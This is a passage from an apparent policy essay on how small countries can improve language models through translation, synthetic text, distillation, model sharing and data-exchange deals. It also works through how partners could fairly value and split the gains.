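Instead of pooling data, a country can machine-translate as much English text as it likes into its own language, and it can choose the best text to translate. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on one takes, so translating 60 billion tokens with a model of about 3 billion parameters would take roughly a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on the result. In earlier experiments with maths problems and worked solutions, translations into the target language were a good substitute for a partner's data.

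Translating English text into Finnish gives a model more practice in Finnish and passes on general knowledge from the English. It also passes on the translator's errors and unnatural phrasing, which are likely to be worst in the languages that most need more text. It can't supply what is missing from the original, such as the contents of a Greek land register.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained with and without documents that contain more than one language. These documents made up less than 2% of the text, but translation depended critically on them, especially on sentences paired with their translations. Performance on other cross-lingual tasks hardly changed without them. If Finland and Greece want a model that translates directly between their languages, a small collection of paired text, some of which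 EU law already provides, is probably worth more than a large exchange of ordinary text.

A model can also write new training text instead of translating existing text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Their 2024 review found that training on model-written text worked well in maths, programming and games, where a program can check the output. Elsewhere the evidence was mixed, and models trained repeatedly on their own output produced more uniform and less realistic text, although mixing in human text reduced the problem.

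For Finland, synthetic text therefore works best for skills that also transfer well between languages, which weakens the case for pooling where transfer is strongest. A model can't generate correct facts about Greek permits that it never learned, so synthetic text doesn't weaken the case for sharing local records.

### Learning from someone else's model

In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A country that does this gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training data without seeing the data.

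The American and Chinese governments now disagree about distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

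Nobody outside the companies can settle how much distillation contributed, but the dispute shows a weakness in any plan to keep data scarce. A country that refuses to share its training data but sells access to the model still gives away part of what the model learned from that data. Finland could avoid a similar dispute by distilling from an open model whose licence allows it.

Partners can also train models separately on their own data and then exchange or merge them, which Verma and colleagues call the model-sharing mode. This suits data that is too sensitive or too large to move, although the law may treat the model as containing the data. It also creates new difficulties, since one partner may lack whole categories of data that another has, or use different labels for the same things.

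Most small countries can start from a model that already exists. In *EstLLM* (2026), researchers continued pretraining a multilingual model on about 35 billion tokens, with additional Estonian. Training on a mixture of languages gave better results on Estonian tests than training on Estonian alone, though human judges had no significant preference overall. Training on the text more than once did not substantially improve results.

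That last finding limits the advice to repeat native text, because the advice is based on models trained from scratch. A country that adapts an already trained model may gain less from a second pass over the same text, so new text would be worth relatively more to it.

### Who gains, and who should pay?

An equal exchange of tokens may not be fair, because transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose Finland and Greece swap 20 billion tokens each. For training a model in Finnish, a Greek token is worth 0.2 of a Finnish one, but for training a model in Greek, a Finnish token is worth −0.1 of a Greek one. Finland gains the equivalent of 4 billion Finnish tokens. Greece would lose the equivalent of 2 billion Greek tokens if it trained on the Finnish text, so it leaves the text unused and gains nothing.

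How evenly the two sides benefit also depends on the unit. In the example of the large and the small language, each side gained the equivalent of 5 billion native tokens, but loss fell about 400 times as much for the small language. Neither unit measures what the improvement is worth to the people who use the models, and a tiny improvement may be worth a lot in a language with many more users.

The partners could agree on a value in money instead. Suppose the better model is worth €10 million to the small country and €1 million to the large one. An even split gives each €5.5 million, so the small country pays the large one €4.5 million. For two partners, Shapley values give the same division.

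The price depends on what each side could get without the agreement. If the small country can get nine-tenths of its improvement from public text, the pool adds only €1 million for each side, and neither owes the other anything. Free English text therefore weakens the bargaining position of any large partner that wants to charge for data in its language. A small country whose archives exist nowhere else is in a stronger position than the size of its collection suggests, if someone wants what is in them.

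A split like this assumes that each country cares only about its own result, but rivals also care about how their results compare. In the example, pooling barely improves the large country's model and makes its partner's far better. If the two compete to sell language services, or distrust each other's armed forces, the large country might refuse an exchange that would benefit both.

Shared data also can't be taken back. Once a partner has a copy, it can train any number of models on it, and the original owner may not be able to tell. Access to a model through a website or API is easier to withdraw, so it is safer to offer a rival, though the rival could still distil the model by training its own on the outputs.

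Partners can reduce the uncertainty before they sign. Verma and colleagues suggest accepting a partner's data only if it passes thresholds for both quality and value. For language data, each side could hand over a sample, and both could train models with and without it. The test models would need to be large enough, because in earlier experiments foreign text harmed the smallest models but not those with a few billion parameters. For a fair comparison, the same model without the partner's sample would need another pass through its native text, some free English and whatever the country could translate for itself.
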